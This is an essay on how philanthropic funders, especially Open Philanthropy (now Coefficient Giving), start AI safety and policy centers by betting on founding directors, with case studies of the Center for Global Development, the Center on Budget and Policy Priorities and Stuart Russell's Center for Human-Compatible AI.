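# Betting on a Founding Director: How Philanthropists Start AI Safety and AI Policy Centers

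## What a founding director is and how a funder starts a center

A founding director is the first head of a new research or policy center, who sets its agenda, makes its first hires and gives it its initial reputation. Since 2016, philanthropists have funded several new centers concerned with the risks of artificial intelligence, and in several cases the funder's judgement of the director seems to have mattered as much as anything in the written plan. Two of the earliest are the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, under Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy made the founding grants for both.

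The Berkeley center does AI safety research, which is technical work on making AI systems do what people want and detecting when they don't. Most people in the field are computer scientists, and they worry most about failures that could become catastrophic as AI systems grow more capable. CSET does AI policy analysis, which is the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should respond to AI. Luke Muehlhauser, in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, separates research on what good AI governance would be from the work of getting it adopted. A policy center usually has to do some of both.

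Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then the couple had given over $4 billion through it, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Other donors now use its advice too, but Good Ventures remains the main source of money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruiting post from its AI staff, put Good Ventures' expected contribution to AI grants that year at roughly $1 billion.

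### What the funder took from history

Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university center that studies philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz started out with a lot of money and no fixed idea of where to give it. That may be part of why Open Philanthropy put so much effort in its early years into learning what earlier philanthropists had achieved and how. Two of its conclusions are relevant to centers.

Founding centers is a normal way to build up a young academic field, and it often works. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, looked most closely at bioethics. The Rockefeller Foundation gave the Hastings Center much of its initial funding, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students, and its early members wrote two of the most influential documents in the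 field. Muehlhauser guessed that the funders spent $10–20 million in all by the end of the 1970s. He thought they were also lucky, because doctors had left medical ethics for others to take up.

"Often works" is a loose finding, though. Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled AI safety as it stood in 2016 and partly because good histories of them existed, and a center that closed after three years is less likely to have one. His study supports the view that centers can do a great deal for a field, but it doesn't give a success rate.

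Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, was more surprised by his other conclusion, that funders often take the lead in starting nonprofits. He writes in *Funder-Initiated Startups* that he had expected nonprofits to begin as companies do, with an entrepreneur who has an idea and then looks for money. But funders had led in starting the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank on policy toward poor countries; the news organization ProPublica; and several global health bodies that the Gates Foundation helped create. He also skimmed the Wikipedia pages of ten major American think tanks and found that funders had played a major part in starting five, including Brookings, Cato and Heritage.

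His explanations were admittedly guesses. Investors all want returns, so a founder can pitch a company to any of them, but philanthropists want very different things from one another. Someone with an idea for a nonprofit may not bother to write it up until a donor with the right interests comes along. A nonprofit also can't easily prove itself through its own earnings before it raises money. And its founder takes a financial risk with no chance of getting rich, which is a poor offer for a senior person with a good job. If that is right, the kind of people funders want as directors need funding before they will start.

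Karnofsky's evidence has the same gap as Muehlhauser's, because his list includes only organizations that grew prominent enough for him to come across. He concluded from it that a funder could create an organization, but that this was "something of a last resort" because it takes far more work than supporting an existing one. That caution has since faded. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* described helping to create missing organizations as part of a grantmaker's job, and the funder opened a standing call for founders, *Project Tailwind*.

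### How a center comes into being

In outline, the funder chooses a gap to fill, looks for a leader, agrees on a host institution and makes the grant. The leader then hires. The late-2025 notice *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, from the funder's AI governance team, describes the early steps as "active grantmaking", in which the funder scopes a project that would fill a critical gap, headhunts a founder and persuades that person to take the money. In passive grantmaking, the funder waits for applications and chooses among them.

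The best account of the whole sequence comes from outside AI. *The Founding of the Center for Global Development*, a case study by Benjamin Soskis that Open Philanthropy commissioned, draws on interviews with all three of the center's founders. The donor, Ed Scott, had made a fortune in software. One night in 2000 he watched a documentary about Nicaragua's debts, and he then found no debt relief organization he could just send money to. His own idea was to fly former presidents around the world in a private jet to lobby for debt forgiveness. The think tank came up at a meeting in Washington in the summer of 2001, when Gene Sperling, who had run President Clinton's National Economic Council, told him that the White House had never had anyone to go to for credible answers about development. The center is a standard example of a funder founding something, but while Scott brought the cause and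 the money, by his own recollection the idea of a center came from someone else.

Tim Geithner, a former Treasury official, then drew up a list of candidates to lead the center, and Scott asked people he trusted to vet them. Within an hour, two of his advisers separately recommended Nancy Birdsall, an economist who had held senior posts at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Scott began by paying for a book on debt policy that Birdsall co-wrote. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank on tax and spending, had started in much the same way in 1981. Karnofsky (2016) relates in *History of Philanthropy Case Study* that the two men at the Field Foundation who conceived the center had already worked with Bob Greenstein on a smaller project and never considered anyone else to run it.

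*What's wrong with grantmaking*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that active grantmaking assumes the grantmaker happens to know suitable people. The history mostly supports this. Scott is a partial exception, because he knew nobody in development when he started, but he used an existing network that had just finished a campaign for debt relief and was looking for its next project.

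A host provides what a new center doesn't yet have, such as offices, a payroll and a recognized name. Scott insisted on independence, partly because he wanted a hand in running the place, so the Center for Global Development stayed at an established think tank, the Institute for International Economics, for only its first six months. The AI centers at Berkeley and Georgetown became permanent parts of their universities, which were the legal recipients of the grants. At Berkeley, Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded academic center would help AI safety become accepted as part of mainstream computer science. Georgetown's attraction was its School of Foreign Service, which had what Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* called "extensive networks in security policy".

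The grant has to be long as well as large. In November 2001 Scott pledged $25 million, with $5 million for the host and the rest for Birdsall to spend over about five years. Open Philanthropy also made five-year commitments, of $5,555,550 to Berkeley and $55 million to Georgetown. Todd Moss of the Center for Global Development told Soskis that the length matters because nobody leaves a good job at the World Bank or a university for an employer that might not be able to pay them in two years. Scott paid out quarterly, but his pledge helped Birdsall recruit before the cash arrived, and people came from the World Bank and the US Treasury because they had heard about the commitment.

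The real order of events is often messier. At Berkeley the person came first. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) records several conversations with Russell about supporting his work before anyone discussed a center in concrete terms, and those concrete talks began only after the funder had made AI a major priority for 2016. The alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving and colleagues set up the nonprofit Resolution in June 2026, and its founding team had already published a plan when Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant became public, which Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates to July. Twelve days after a first conversation with the funder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got approval for an initial $10 million to establish an institute, which can't have left much time to scope a gap and list candidates.

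This makes "funder-initiated" an imprecise label. It is most useful in a broad sense, for a center whose basic idea or timing came from the funder rather than an applicant. Even then, the records can be vague. In a later grant, Open Philanthropy described CSET as "incubated by our January 2019 support", which could equally describe a center that the funder conceived or one that Matheny proposed.

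### What the director controls

An established center has publications, former staff and a history of spending money well or badly. A new one has none of these, and a funder usually can't learn much from its plan either. Open Philanthropy listed research topics on which the Berkeley center "may focus". CSET's stated goals were to assess developments in key technologies, write for policymakers and train people for policy jobs, and almost any competent think tank in the field could have adopted them. The funder is left to examine the past work of the person in charge and what others say about that person. For CSET, Open Philanthropy spoke to leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking, in effect checking references. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) states that leadership matters even more than usual in a new organization. Open Philanthropy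 made the grant as part of "hits-based" giving, in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes.

For roughly the first two years, the director largely controls four things, the most obvious of which is the agenda. Scott had come to the subject through debt, but Birdsall talked him into a center that would cover development in general. She told an early recruit, Ruth Levine, that she had $20 million to do whatever she wanted with. Scott did push back, mainly by demanding practical proposals when Birdsall's instinct was to protect research for its own sake, but he left most decisions to her.

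The first hires can also change the agenda. Global health was not among the center's original topics, but Levine asked to work on it, and Birdsall agreed provided that Levine raised the money. This brought the center close to the Gates Foundation, which later became one of its largest supporters.

Until a center has produced work, it also has to rely on its director's standing for its reputation. That standing affects the fourth thing, later fundraising. In its first three years the Center for Global Development raised $10 million from donors other than Scott. Henry Manne, who built up the economic analysis of law as an academic field in the United States, is a still stronger example. He organized and raised the money for the first law-school center on the subject, which began in Miami, moved to Emory University and ended up at George Mason University. The center survived both moves, but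 it probably would not have survived two changes of director as easily in those years. This dependence creates key-person risk, the danger that a center loses its value or direction if one individual leaves or fails.

### Senior academics and policy entrepreneurs

Most directors of AI centers are either senior academics or policy entrepreneurs. A senior academic is an established professor known for their research, who usually keeps a university chair while directing the center. They can make a doubtful subject respectable to colleagues and attract doctoral students to it. A policy entrepreneur uses their time, reputation and contacts to get government to adopt ideas, and knows which officials need an answer and by when.

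Real directors mix the two. Matheny, the policy entrepreneur in the Georgetown case, has a doctorate in economics, and Russell, whose textbook a large share of the world's AI students have learned from, also advises governments. Birdsall was both from the start. Soskis's interviewees credited her success to academic credibility, which let her hire good economists, and a policy entrepreneur's sense of which issue was about to matter. Several of them thought this combination was rare. The labels describe the main source of a director's authority, but they are a poor guide to what that director can do.

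A director's background gives some indication of how he or she will spend the week. A professor who keeps a university chair still has students and a research program, so an executive director tends to handle much of the daily management, and may or may not have a say in the center's intellectual direction. A policy entrepreneur is more likely to run the center full time. But the contacts that make such a person worth backing also make him or her an obvious candidate for senior government jobs.

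## The argument for funding a person rather than a plan

Two essays by Karnofsky, from 2016 and 2017, give most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for leaving a center's agenda, hiring and much of its fundraising to one person. Neither is specifically about AI centers, but together they explain fairly well why Open Philanthropy was willing to start some.

### From expected value to "strong leadership"

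Karnofsky wrote the 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy to explain hits-based giving. He starts from expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. He compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. He counts the two grants as equally promising because each has an expected value of 500 deaths prevented.

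On its own, the example is not an argument for taking risks. A funder who accepts it should be willing to back work that will probably fail, if success would be big enough, but should be just as happy with the safe grant. The funder in the example also knows the odds, which no funder does for a new center. If a funder made ten of the risky grants, and their results were independent, there would be a 35% chance that all ten failed. It would take 22 to bring that chance below 10%. Someone who cares only about expected value shouldn't mind, but a funder who hopes to see the successes make up for the failures needs to make many grants, and few funders start more than a handful of centers.

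Karnofsky's other reasons for favoring risk are mainly historical. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on farming in poor countries that is now widely credited with starting the Green Revolution and saving over a billion people from starvation. Jonathan Eig, in *The Birth of the Pill*, credits Katharine McCormick with being the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Steve Teles, in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, describes donors who spent heavily on long-term goals without being able to predict whether they would succeed, and who ended up changing the American legal profession. Karnofsky thinks any one of these successes could make up for many failures. He adds that philanthropists are well placed to take such risks because they don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience, and that venture capitalists already work in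 much the same way.

He then dropped the sensible-sounding rules that would tend to rule out the biggest successes. Open Philanthropy would not insist on strong evidence or a high probability of success, and it would accept controversy. It would listen to experts without deferring to them, though he thought it a bad sign if no expert agreed. It also would not expect to justify every grant fully in writing, because he feared that staff who were thinking about the public write-up would avoid grants that were hard to explain. To prevent this, he had other staff write the public version late in the process, after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

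A funder that has given up all of this needs another way to tell a good risky grant from a bad one. Karnofsky suggests asking how important, neglected and tractable the problem is, and what the most good and the most harm the project could plausibly do would be. Beyond that, he relies on people who know the subject deeply. Foundation staff don't have time to master every subject themselves, so they have to find these people and build enough trust in them to act on what they are excited about.

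He argues that when many people with different views have to agree, their decision will probably be defensible but is unlikely to be extraordinary. He guesses that extraordinary decisions come from one person's distinctive view, based on knowledge that is hard to pass on in full. He concludes that as few people as possible should decide, and within Open Philanthropy he wanted the best-informed staff member on each cause to largely determine its grants. But the person running a funded organization usually knows more than that staff member does. By the same reasoning, a funder should support strong leadership with few or no conditions, instead of paying "unremarkable people/organizations to carry out plans that appeal to us".

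The argument depends heavily on that guess about where extraordinary decisions come from. Committees filter out terrible strange ideas as well as brilliant ones. Karnofsky's advice to consider the worst plausible case is hard to apply when the leader will decide later what the money is for. His comparison is also easier than the choice a funder usually faces, since almost anyone would take a strong leader over an unremarkable one with an attractive plan. It's harder to know what to do about a strong leader whose plan looks mistaken, or one who would happily accept a few conditions.

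### One center, funded three ways

Karnofsky (2017) argues in *Projects, People and Processes* that a few donors with a great deal of money can't personally understand enough opportunities to spend it well, so they have to delegate. He describes three ways to do this, using research on malaria treatments as his example, but an imaginary AI center shows the differences more clearly here. Suppose a donor wants to spend $20 million on a center that tests whether AI systems could help someone make a biological weapon.

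Under project-based funding, the donor's program officer, the employee who finds and recommends grants, looks for a good plan. It might specify 15 staff, three sets of tests and regular reports to two government agencies. The officer presents the plan to the donor, who decides whether it will work despite knowing less than the officer, who knows less than the people who would run the center. In Karnofsky's experience, officers in this position often recommend what they can easily justify instead of what they think is best. A plan for testing AI systems may also be outdated by the time the center has hired anyone, because the systems have changed.

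With process-based funding, the donor publishes a call for proposals and appoints a panel. Each reviewer scores each proposal on fixed criteria, such as the importance of the work and the applicants' experience, and the scores determine the winner through a formula set in advance. The US National Institutes of Health often uses this kind of system. It brings in expertise the donor lacks and makes favoritism harder. But applicants learn to write for the scorers, and the process is slow and unpredictable. Program officers also can't speak frankly with candidates about their chances, which would probably put off a senior official who has to resign from a job first. An applicant who thinks the center should do something other than testing is likely to lose points for it, even if they're right.

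People-based funding begins with the director. The officer might choose a biologist who has run a government laboratory and shown good judgment on weapons for 20 years. The donor then defers to the officer, and the officer to the biologist. Six months later the biologist might conclude that tests matter less than getting companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and move half the staff to that work. A donor who had funded a project could reasonably complain, but this donor funded the biologist to make such decisions. Karnofsky thinks this approach gives the best results when a funder does it well, and he calls it ideal for hits-based giving.

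Most funders mix the three, and the mix can differ from one level to the next. A donor may trust a program officer completely while the officer demands a detailed plan from every applicant. Karnofsky was trying out a "50/40/10" rule for the upper level, where he and Tuna signed off on program officers' recommendations. They wanted to understand and be excited about at least half of an officer's portfolio. For another 40%, they only needed to see how a grant might look very exciting to someone with more context. They would defer entirely on the last 10%, even if they saw no case for a grant, as long as the possible harm was manageable.

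The rule lets an officer earn trust on some grants and use it on others. Karnofsky doesn't say whether the percentages refer to dollars or to the number of grants, which matters for a grant as large as one for a new center. If they refer to dollars, an officer with $100 million to give would have only $10 million in the last 10%, too little for the $20 million testing center. The two people at the top would have to find the center at least potentially exciting themselves. Founding grants are therefore among the least likely to be approved on an officer's word alone.

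Even when Karnofsky is mainly betting on people, he asks them to outline the projects they have in mind. The outline helps the funder judge whether they share its goals and whether the money will let them do much more than they could have done without it. Once the planned work looks sensible, he prefers to give the money without conditions, in case the plans change. He admits that all the questions make Open Philanthropy's work look very project-based, but he thinks of them as spot checks on whether it is trusting the right people.

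### Judging people, and giving to friends

Karnofsky acknowledges that people-based funding depends above all on picking the right people, and that he knew of no reliable way to do that quickly. Hiring had taught Open Philanthropy that the only good way to evaluate someone was to work with them for an extended period, and other organizations had told it the same. This is hard to do with a candidate for founding director, who is typically a senior person with a job elsewhere. There is some experimental evidence on backing people, mostly from science and venture capital, but little of it concerns new policy centers.

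He also worries about choosing people for being generally impressive. They tend to have succeeded already in popular fields, whereas Open Philanthropy was looking for neglected ones. A funder that looked for the most distinguished person in AI in 2016 would probably have found someone famous for making AI systems more capable. Open Philanthropy had to look for someone distinguished who also cared about a problem that most distinguished people ignored, which left far fewer candidates.

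The remaining objection is that a funder who defers to people may end up funding them because of personal relationships. Karnofsky defended his practice against this objection in the 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. The organization had hired program officers partly for their connections, and they were often friends with the best advisers and grantees in their fields. Karnofsky himself belonged to the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and he shared a house with some of them. He argued that if he asked his friends not to advise him or apply for money, he would lose some of the opinions he valued most. And because a very few projects may account for most of a funder's impact, excluding even a few of the best could greatly reduce that impact.

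He accepted that such ties greatly raise the risk of bias and proposed safeguards. Staff would tell decision-makers about relevant relationships, look hard for opposing views, and get input from colleagues without such ties. Key staff would also try to understand the most important issues for themselves instead of relying on friends.

The defense is only partly convincing. It works best for advice, because most knowledgeable people in a small field will know each other, and a funder who listened only to strangers would be badly informed. But Karnofsky treats advising and asking for money together, and they can be separated. He considers only a rule that would keep friends out, but the usual remedy for a conflict of interest is for the official to step aside while someone else decides, which leaves the friend free to apply.

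His point about rare successes also applies to people he had never met. If missing one outstanding project is a serious loss, so is missing one run by a stranger, and there are many more strangers than acquaintances. It also seems odd that he finds social ties less troubling under a hits-based approach than under an evidence-based one, since evidence can expose a biased decision. A funder that has stopped requiring evidence, and that may wait ten years to learn whether a grant worked, needs other checks more. Outsiders lost one such check in August 2017, when Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organizations it worked with and edited the essay accordingly.

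### Bob Greenstein and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities

Open Philanthropy had commissioned studies of two think tanks that seemed to fit Karnofsky's argument. According to Karnofsky, the donor in each case searched a wide personal network, found a strong leader for the organization the donor had in mind, committed flexible money at the start, and gave the leader a lot of autonomy while staying closely involved in the early years. The studies give a more complicated and more useful account than his summary.

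Suzanne Kahn's *The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities* recounts the center's founding from interviews and the Field Foundation's archives. Greenstein had run the federal food programs, including food stamps, under President Carter. John Kramer, one of Greenstein's longtime mentors, was president of the foundation's board. Three days after Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election, Kramer called Greenstein to offer a grant for a nonprofit that would defend those programs. Greenstein was interested but couldn't raise money while in office, so Kramer promised to handle the fundraising. The new project hired Greenstein eight days after Reagan's inauguration.

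It had a staff of three. When a preview of Reagan's budget cuts came out, Greenstein contacted Bob Dole, a Republican senator he knew from his government work. Dole asked for one- or two-page analyses of the most damaging cuts by the next day. By Greenstein's account, Dole took the analyses to the budget director and got half of the planned food stamp cuts removed.

The foundation was meanwhile trying to understand why most of Reagan's other cuts had gone through so easily. Its director, Dick Boone, held a series of meetings in 1981, and Greenstein attended several. The participants concluded that anti-poverty groups didn't know how to fight over the federal budget as a whole. Well-known institutes such as Brookings were writing long studies of policies that had already passed. Boone and an associate, Rob Stein, decided that a new organization should analyze proposals quickly, before Congress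 voted on them, and asked Greenstein to lead it.

The donor did have the idea, but it was largely a bigger version of what Greenstein was already doing, which he had based on an analysis office at the Department of Agriculture. This matters for anyone who wants to copy the method, because the foundation did not think up an organization and then look for a suitable stranger to run it. It had also worked with Greenstein for most of a year, and Karnofsky considered working together the only good test of a person. In his summary, Karnofsky took the case as an example of how a small grant can lay the groundwork for a large one.

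Greenstein got wide freedom, and could even have taken the money to an existing organization instead of starting a new one. But the foundation gave only $175,000 in the first year and $150,000 in the second, and Boone warned that the next contribution would be "substantially lower". Boone compensated by introducing Greenstein to other foundations and writing to his contacts around the country. By the mid-1980s the center's annual budget had passed half a million dollars. Karnofsky was struck by how little money it had taken to start an organization under such an accomplished leader, and doubted that grants of that size, even adjusted for inflation, would do the same today.

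One of the center's best decisions came partly from its funder. Boone sat on the board and, about 18 months in, offered Greenstein a little extra money to start working on taxes. The center became the leading advocate for expanding the Earned Income Tax Credit, a federal payment to low-paid workers, and it is now known for that at least as much as for food stamps. Greenstein might have started working on taxes anyway, because a congressional staffer asked for testimony on the same subject at about the same time.

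Stein told Kahn that funding should never be much more complicated than finding a person the donor respects and handing over the money. "Who is the horse that you are betting on?" he asked. His advice also included monitoring the person's performance. He had learned from Boone that a think tank that depends on grants for specific projects can't be innovative, however good the projects are.

Everyone Kahn interviewed gave Greenstein much of the credit, but they were mostly people who had helped create the center, including Greenstein himself, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Almost all of them also thought such a center could not have started ten or twenty years earlier or later. Kahn adds that Greenstein was willing to be told he was wrong. In 1990 a consultant hired by the Rockefeller Foundation criticized the center's work on state policy, and the center recruited someone to rethink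 that work. Greenstein also came to think that his early hiring was backwards. He had hired promising young people and overseen most of the work himself, so the center seemed like "Bob and his assistants". It became much more effective once he hired senior people and let them run whole subjects.

That change probably made it easier for him to leave, but he still led the center for nearly 40 years, during which it grew from four staff to 150. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities announced in *Robert Greenstein to Step Down at End of 2020* that its board planned to start a nationwide search in January 2020. The board chose an insider, Sharon Parrott. According to the center's *CBPP Announces Sharon Parrott as New President*, she had held several posts there over almost three decades, with periods in government in between, and took over on January 1, 2021. She was still president in 2026.

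### Nancy Birdsall and the Center for Global Development

When Ed Scott set out to found the Center for Global Development, a think tank, in 2001, he had no mentor to recommend. He was little known in the development field, so Fred Bergsten, who ran the institute that later hosted the center, agreed to meet him only after a second call from Tim Geithner. Scott found Birdsall through advisers, which makes the center the better precedent for a funder who wants to look beyond friends.

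It also offers something close to a test of how much a leader can do alone. The Overseas Development Council, a Washington think tank on development founded in 1969, lost its main supporter, the Ford Foundation, in the late 1990s. Soskis recounts that in its last year the council offered Birdsall, a board member, the job of turning it around, and she declined. It closed at the end of 2000. A year later Birdsall agreed to lead a new organization on the same subject in the same city, backed by $25 million.

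The person was the same in both cases, but the money and the chance to start afresh were different. Birdsall also thought the council had become too small to produce enough research to satisfy its donors. Luck played a part too, because the September 11, 2001 attacks made poor countries seem important to American security, and governments and foundations then provided new money for development. One former researcher at the council thought it might have recovered if it had lasted a few more years, but Bergsten thought the foundations had given up on it for good.

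Other evidence suggests that the leader mattered, or at least the match between leader and donor. The Wolfensohn Center for Development opened at Brookings in 2005, when interest in development was still high, and had one of the best names in Washington behind it, but it closed in 2010. Ruth Levine, whom Birdsall hired early on, told Soskis that Scott had found Birdsall by "just good luck" and that other choices of director would have produced a much less interesting institution. She may well be right, but nobody can check what those other people would have done.

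Scott was somewhat less hands-off than his reputation suggests. By Levine's account, he would call an idea stupid and then tell the staff to go ahead if they wanted to. But he capped his payments at $5 million a year, and he chaired the board from 2001 until May 2014, according to the Center for Global Development. He attached few conditions and didn't really need them, since a donor who chairs the board can object whenever he likes, but he seems to have given up the power to insist that the staff follow his advice.

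When other funders came in, Scott agreed with Birdsall to slow his payments, which had the useful side effect of prolonging the promise of more money to come. In December 2015, fourteen years after he made a pledge meant to last five, about $3.5 million of it was still unspent. The early money had also let Birdsall turn down grants that didn't suit the center. Todd Moss, who worked there, thought that development think tanks without such a cushion easily turn into consulting firms.

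Birdsall stayed for 15 years. In 2015 the center announced that she would step down as president once a successor was in place and stay on as a senior fellow (Center for Global Development, *Nancy Birdsall to Step Down as CGD President*, 2015). Lawrence Summers, the former US treasury secretary who had succeeded Scott as chair, led the search with a recruitment firm's help. In September 2016 the center named an outsider, Masood Ahmed of the International Monetary Fund, who arrived early the next year (Center for Global Development, 2016). The budget and staff grew by nearly half under Ahmed, the center reported when he decided to leave (Center for Global Development, 2023). The economist Rachel Glennerster became the third president in September 2024.

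Both centers, then, survived losing a founder they had once depended on almost completely. But they had a long time to prepare, and by then each had several major funders and could spend a year looking for a successor before the founder left. A center whose director leaves after two years, while one donor still provides nearly all its funding, is in a much weaker position, and these two cases provide little evidence of how it would fare.

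### How much the successes prove

Karnofsky saw that his historical examples might suffer from survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that turned out well. He replies in a footnote to the 2016 essay that the examples don't come from a huge number of possibilities, because McCormick and the others would probably have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in their issues even before they made their famous gifts.

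This helps a little, because it means the donors weren't a lucky few picked from thousands. But they could still have made a great many bets, and a funder needs to know what proportion paid off. As Karnofsky notes, the examples also show the size of an effect and not its direction, so a person who dislikes the conservative legal movement could count it as a hit for the wrong side. And the examples support taking risks in general more than backing leaders. The Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research could just as well illustrate a donor with a good plan.

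The two think tanks are more relevant, but Open Philanthropy chose to study Greenstein's center partly because it appeared to be a successful institution that funders had helped to establish. The list of commissioned work in Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* shows the same preference. It includes studies of the Affordable Care Act, the campaign for same-sex marriage and the fall in the price of HIV drugs, all famous successes. No study on the list is about a center that a donor founded and then had to close. The Overseas Development Council and the Wolfensohn Center appear only as contrasts to Birdsall's success.

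Hits-based giving can tolerate many failures, but only up to a point, and nobody has counted how many centers fail. Open Philanthropy estimated in 2016 that the Center for Global Development had produced at least ten times as much value for the world's poor as it had spent, which Karnofsky reported as a rough lower bound. Suppose that every successful center produces ten times its cost, that failed ones produce nothing, and that all of them cost the same. If one in five succeeds, the group produces twice its cost. If one in ten succeeds, it only breaks even, and the donor could have done more good by giving to almost any decent charity. The actual return could be higher, since failed centers probably cost less because they close sooner, and the best successes may be worth far more than ten times their cost.

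### The 2025 version

In November 2025, the funder renamed itself Coefficient Giving and replaced the 2016 essay with a new page, *Hits-Based Giving*, as its main statement on the subject. Jeremy Klemin listed the page in the funder's newsletter among explainers of "concepts essential to our grantmaking". The page keeps the example of the 500 and the 5,000 deaths, along with the Green Revolution and the pill. It replaces the example of the conservative legal movement with that of the March of Dimes, the charity that paid for Jonas Salk's work on a polio vaccine.

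Karnofsky had suspected that much of the best philanthropy is likely to fail. Coefficient Giving now takes a more careful tone. It expects some grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. It also suspects that its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favor safer grants even when a riskier one looks better on paper. This is a serious concern for new centers, because the person estimating a center's value has often spent months persuading someone to lead it. A contributor to the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a similar change of mind, from avoiding grants of middling risk to thinking that high-impact grants can be found at any level of risk.

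The biggest change for directors is the evidence the funder wants before trusting them. The phrase about strong leadership with no strings attached is gone. Coefficient Giving now looks for "individuals and teams with strong track records", and calls the link between past performance and future results one of its most consistent findings, though it gives no figures. It tries to fund only people with clear goals and "legible outputs", or results an outsider can recognize. If it isn't sure what success would look like, it doesn't fund the project. Staff must forecast a grant's chances of success and track how the forecasts turn out, which should eventually help with the problem of the missing failures. The passage defending grants to friends is also gone, and no new rule replaces it.

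Greenstein would have passed these tests easily, with a record in government and short analyses that a senator could use the next day. Birdsall is a less obvious case, because her record was excellent but having $20 million to spend as she saw fit is not a clear goal, and the center's distinctive approach took some years to emerge. A strict reader of the new page might have asked her to come back with a plan. Requiring a track record is also a problem in a new field, where hardly anyone has done the work in question and a funder has to decide how much a record in something else should count.

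Funders also find it hard to show clear results. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Alexander Berger admits that he struggled for years to describe the funder's track record crisply, until staff compiled a short summary of its biggest successes for its name change.

The page's best example of a bet on a person is David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington who designs proteins. In 2017 the funder made the first of several large grants to his laboratory. Baker was already a leader in the field, but he had trouble getting steady support from the usual sources for bringing machine learning into protein design, an idea that was then unproven. The laboratory used the money to expand and to build AI tools that other scientists now rely on. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, though Coefficient Giving claims only to have helped.

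Baker's case is a good answer to the worry that backing impressive people means backing popular work, because he was impressive and his work still lacked money. But he was a fairly easy choice compared with a founding director. He already had a laboratory, a staff and years of results in the same line of research, and the funder could assess a specific idea as well as the person. The funder couldn't know whether the method would work. With a new center, a funder also doesn't know whether someone who has done one job very well can do a different one.

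## Stuart Russell and the Center for Human-Compatible AI

When Open Philanthropy agreed to pay for a center at Berkeley in 2016, Stuart Russell had been teaching there for about 30 years. He had chaired the department of electrical engineering and computer sciences and co-written the standard AI textbook, and he was already doing research on AI safety. That spring he and Anca Dragan, a roboticist in his department, taught a graduate course called Human-Compatible AI. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) took its name and much of its subject from the course.

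Concrete talks about a center began in 2016, and Open Philanthropy had awarded the grant by August 29, so the talks lasted at most about eight months. It is unclear from Open Philanthropy's account who first suggested a center. But Russell didn't plan to announce one without substantial new money, and Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else who was likely to provide it soon. The funder therefore determined at least the timing, so CHAI counts as a funder-initiated center in the broad sense.

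### Why Russell

Open Philanthropy thought Russell was more focused on the risks of advanced AI, particularly those it worried about most, than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority it knew of. It also considered him an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field.

The account names no other candidates, so a reader can't tell whether the staff compared several people or were explaining a choice they had already made. They probably didn't search much, since the talks had begun with Russell's own research. The account also doesn't discuss whether he would be good at running a center, although he presumably had some relevant experience as a former department chair.

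Open Philanthropy believed that supporting Russell's work in general was likely to be beneficial, which makes the bet look safer than most bets on a new organization. Even if the center had never become more than a name for his laboratory, the money would still have paid for research that the funder wanted.

It also expected a center to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps move into the field, and to let people already in the field spend more time on it. These effects on researchers' careers would take years to show.

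### The budget and the forecast

Spread over five years, the $5,555,550 comes to about $1.1 million a year. Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and roughly $7 million a year later on. Open Philanthropy was therefore offering 56–74% of the first year's budget, but only 16% of the later annual budget.

Russell's other grants covered little of the gap. He had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust in Britain. He had already committed most of this money, or soon would. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7–10 million over ten years. Even if he had won the full amount and spent all of it on the center, that grant and Open Philanthropy's together would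 have come to $2.1 million a year, less than a third of the $7 million. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, which was months away and very uncertain.

Five years is a long commitment for a donor, but the grant covered only about one generation of CHAI's early doctoral students, who generally took four to seven years to finish.

Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the center had a reasonably good reputation in the field. The spending condition was harder to meet, because the center would need about $900,000 a year from other donors and enough people to spend it on. The reputation condition required only one favorable adviser. The forecast was therefore mostly a test of fundraising and hiring. It was a very modest test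 for a funder that practiced hits-based giving, because a center could easily pass it without doing anything important.

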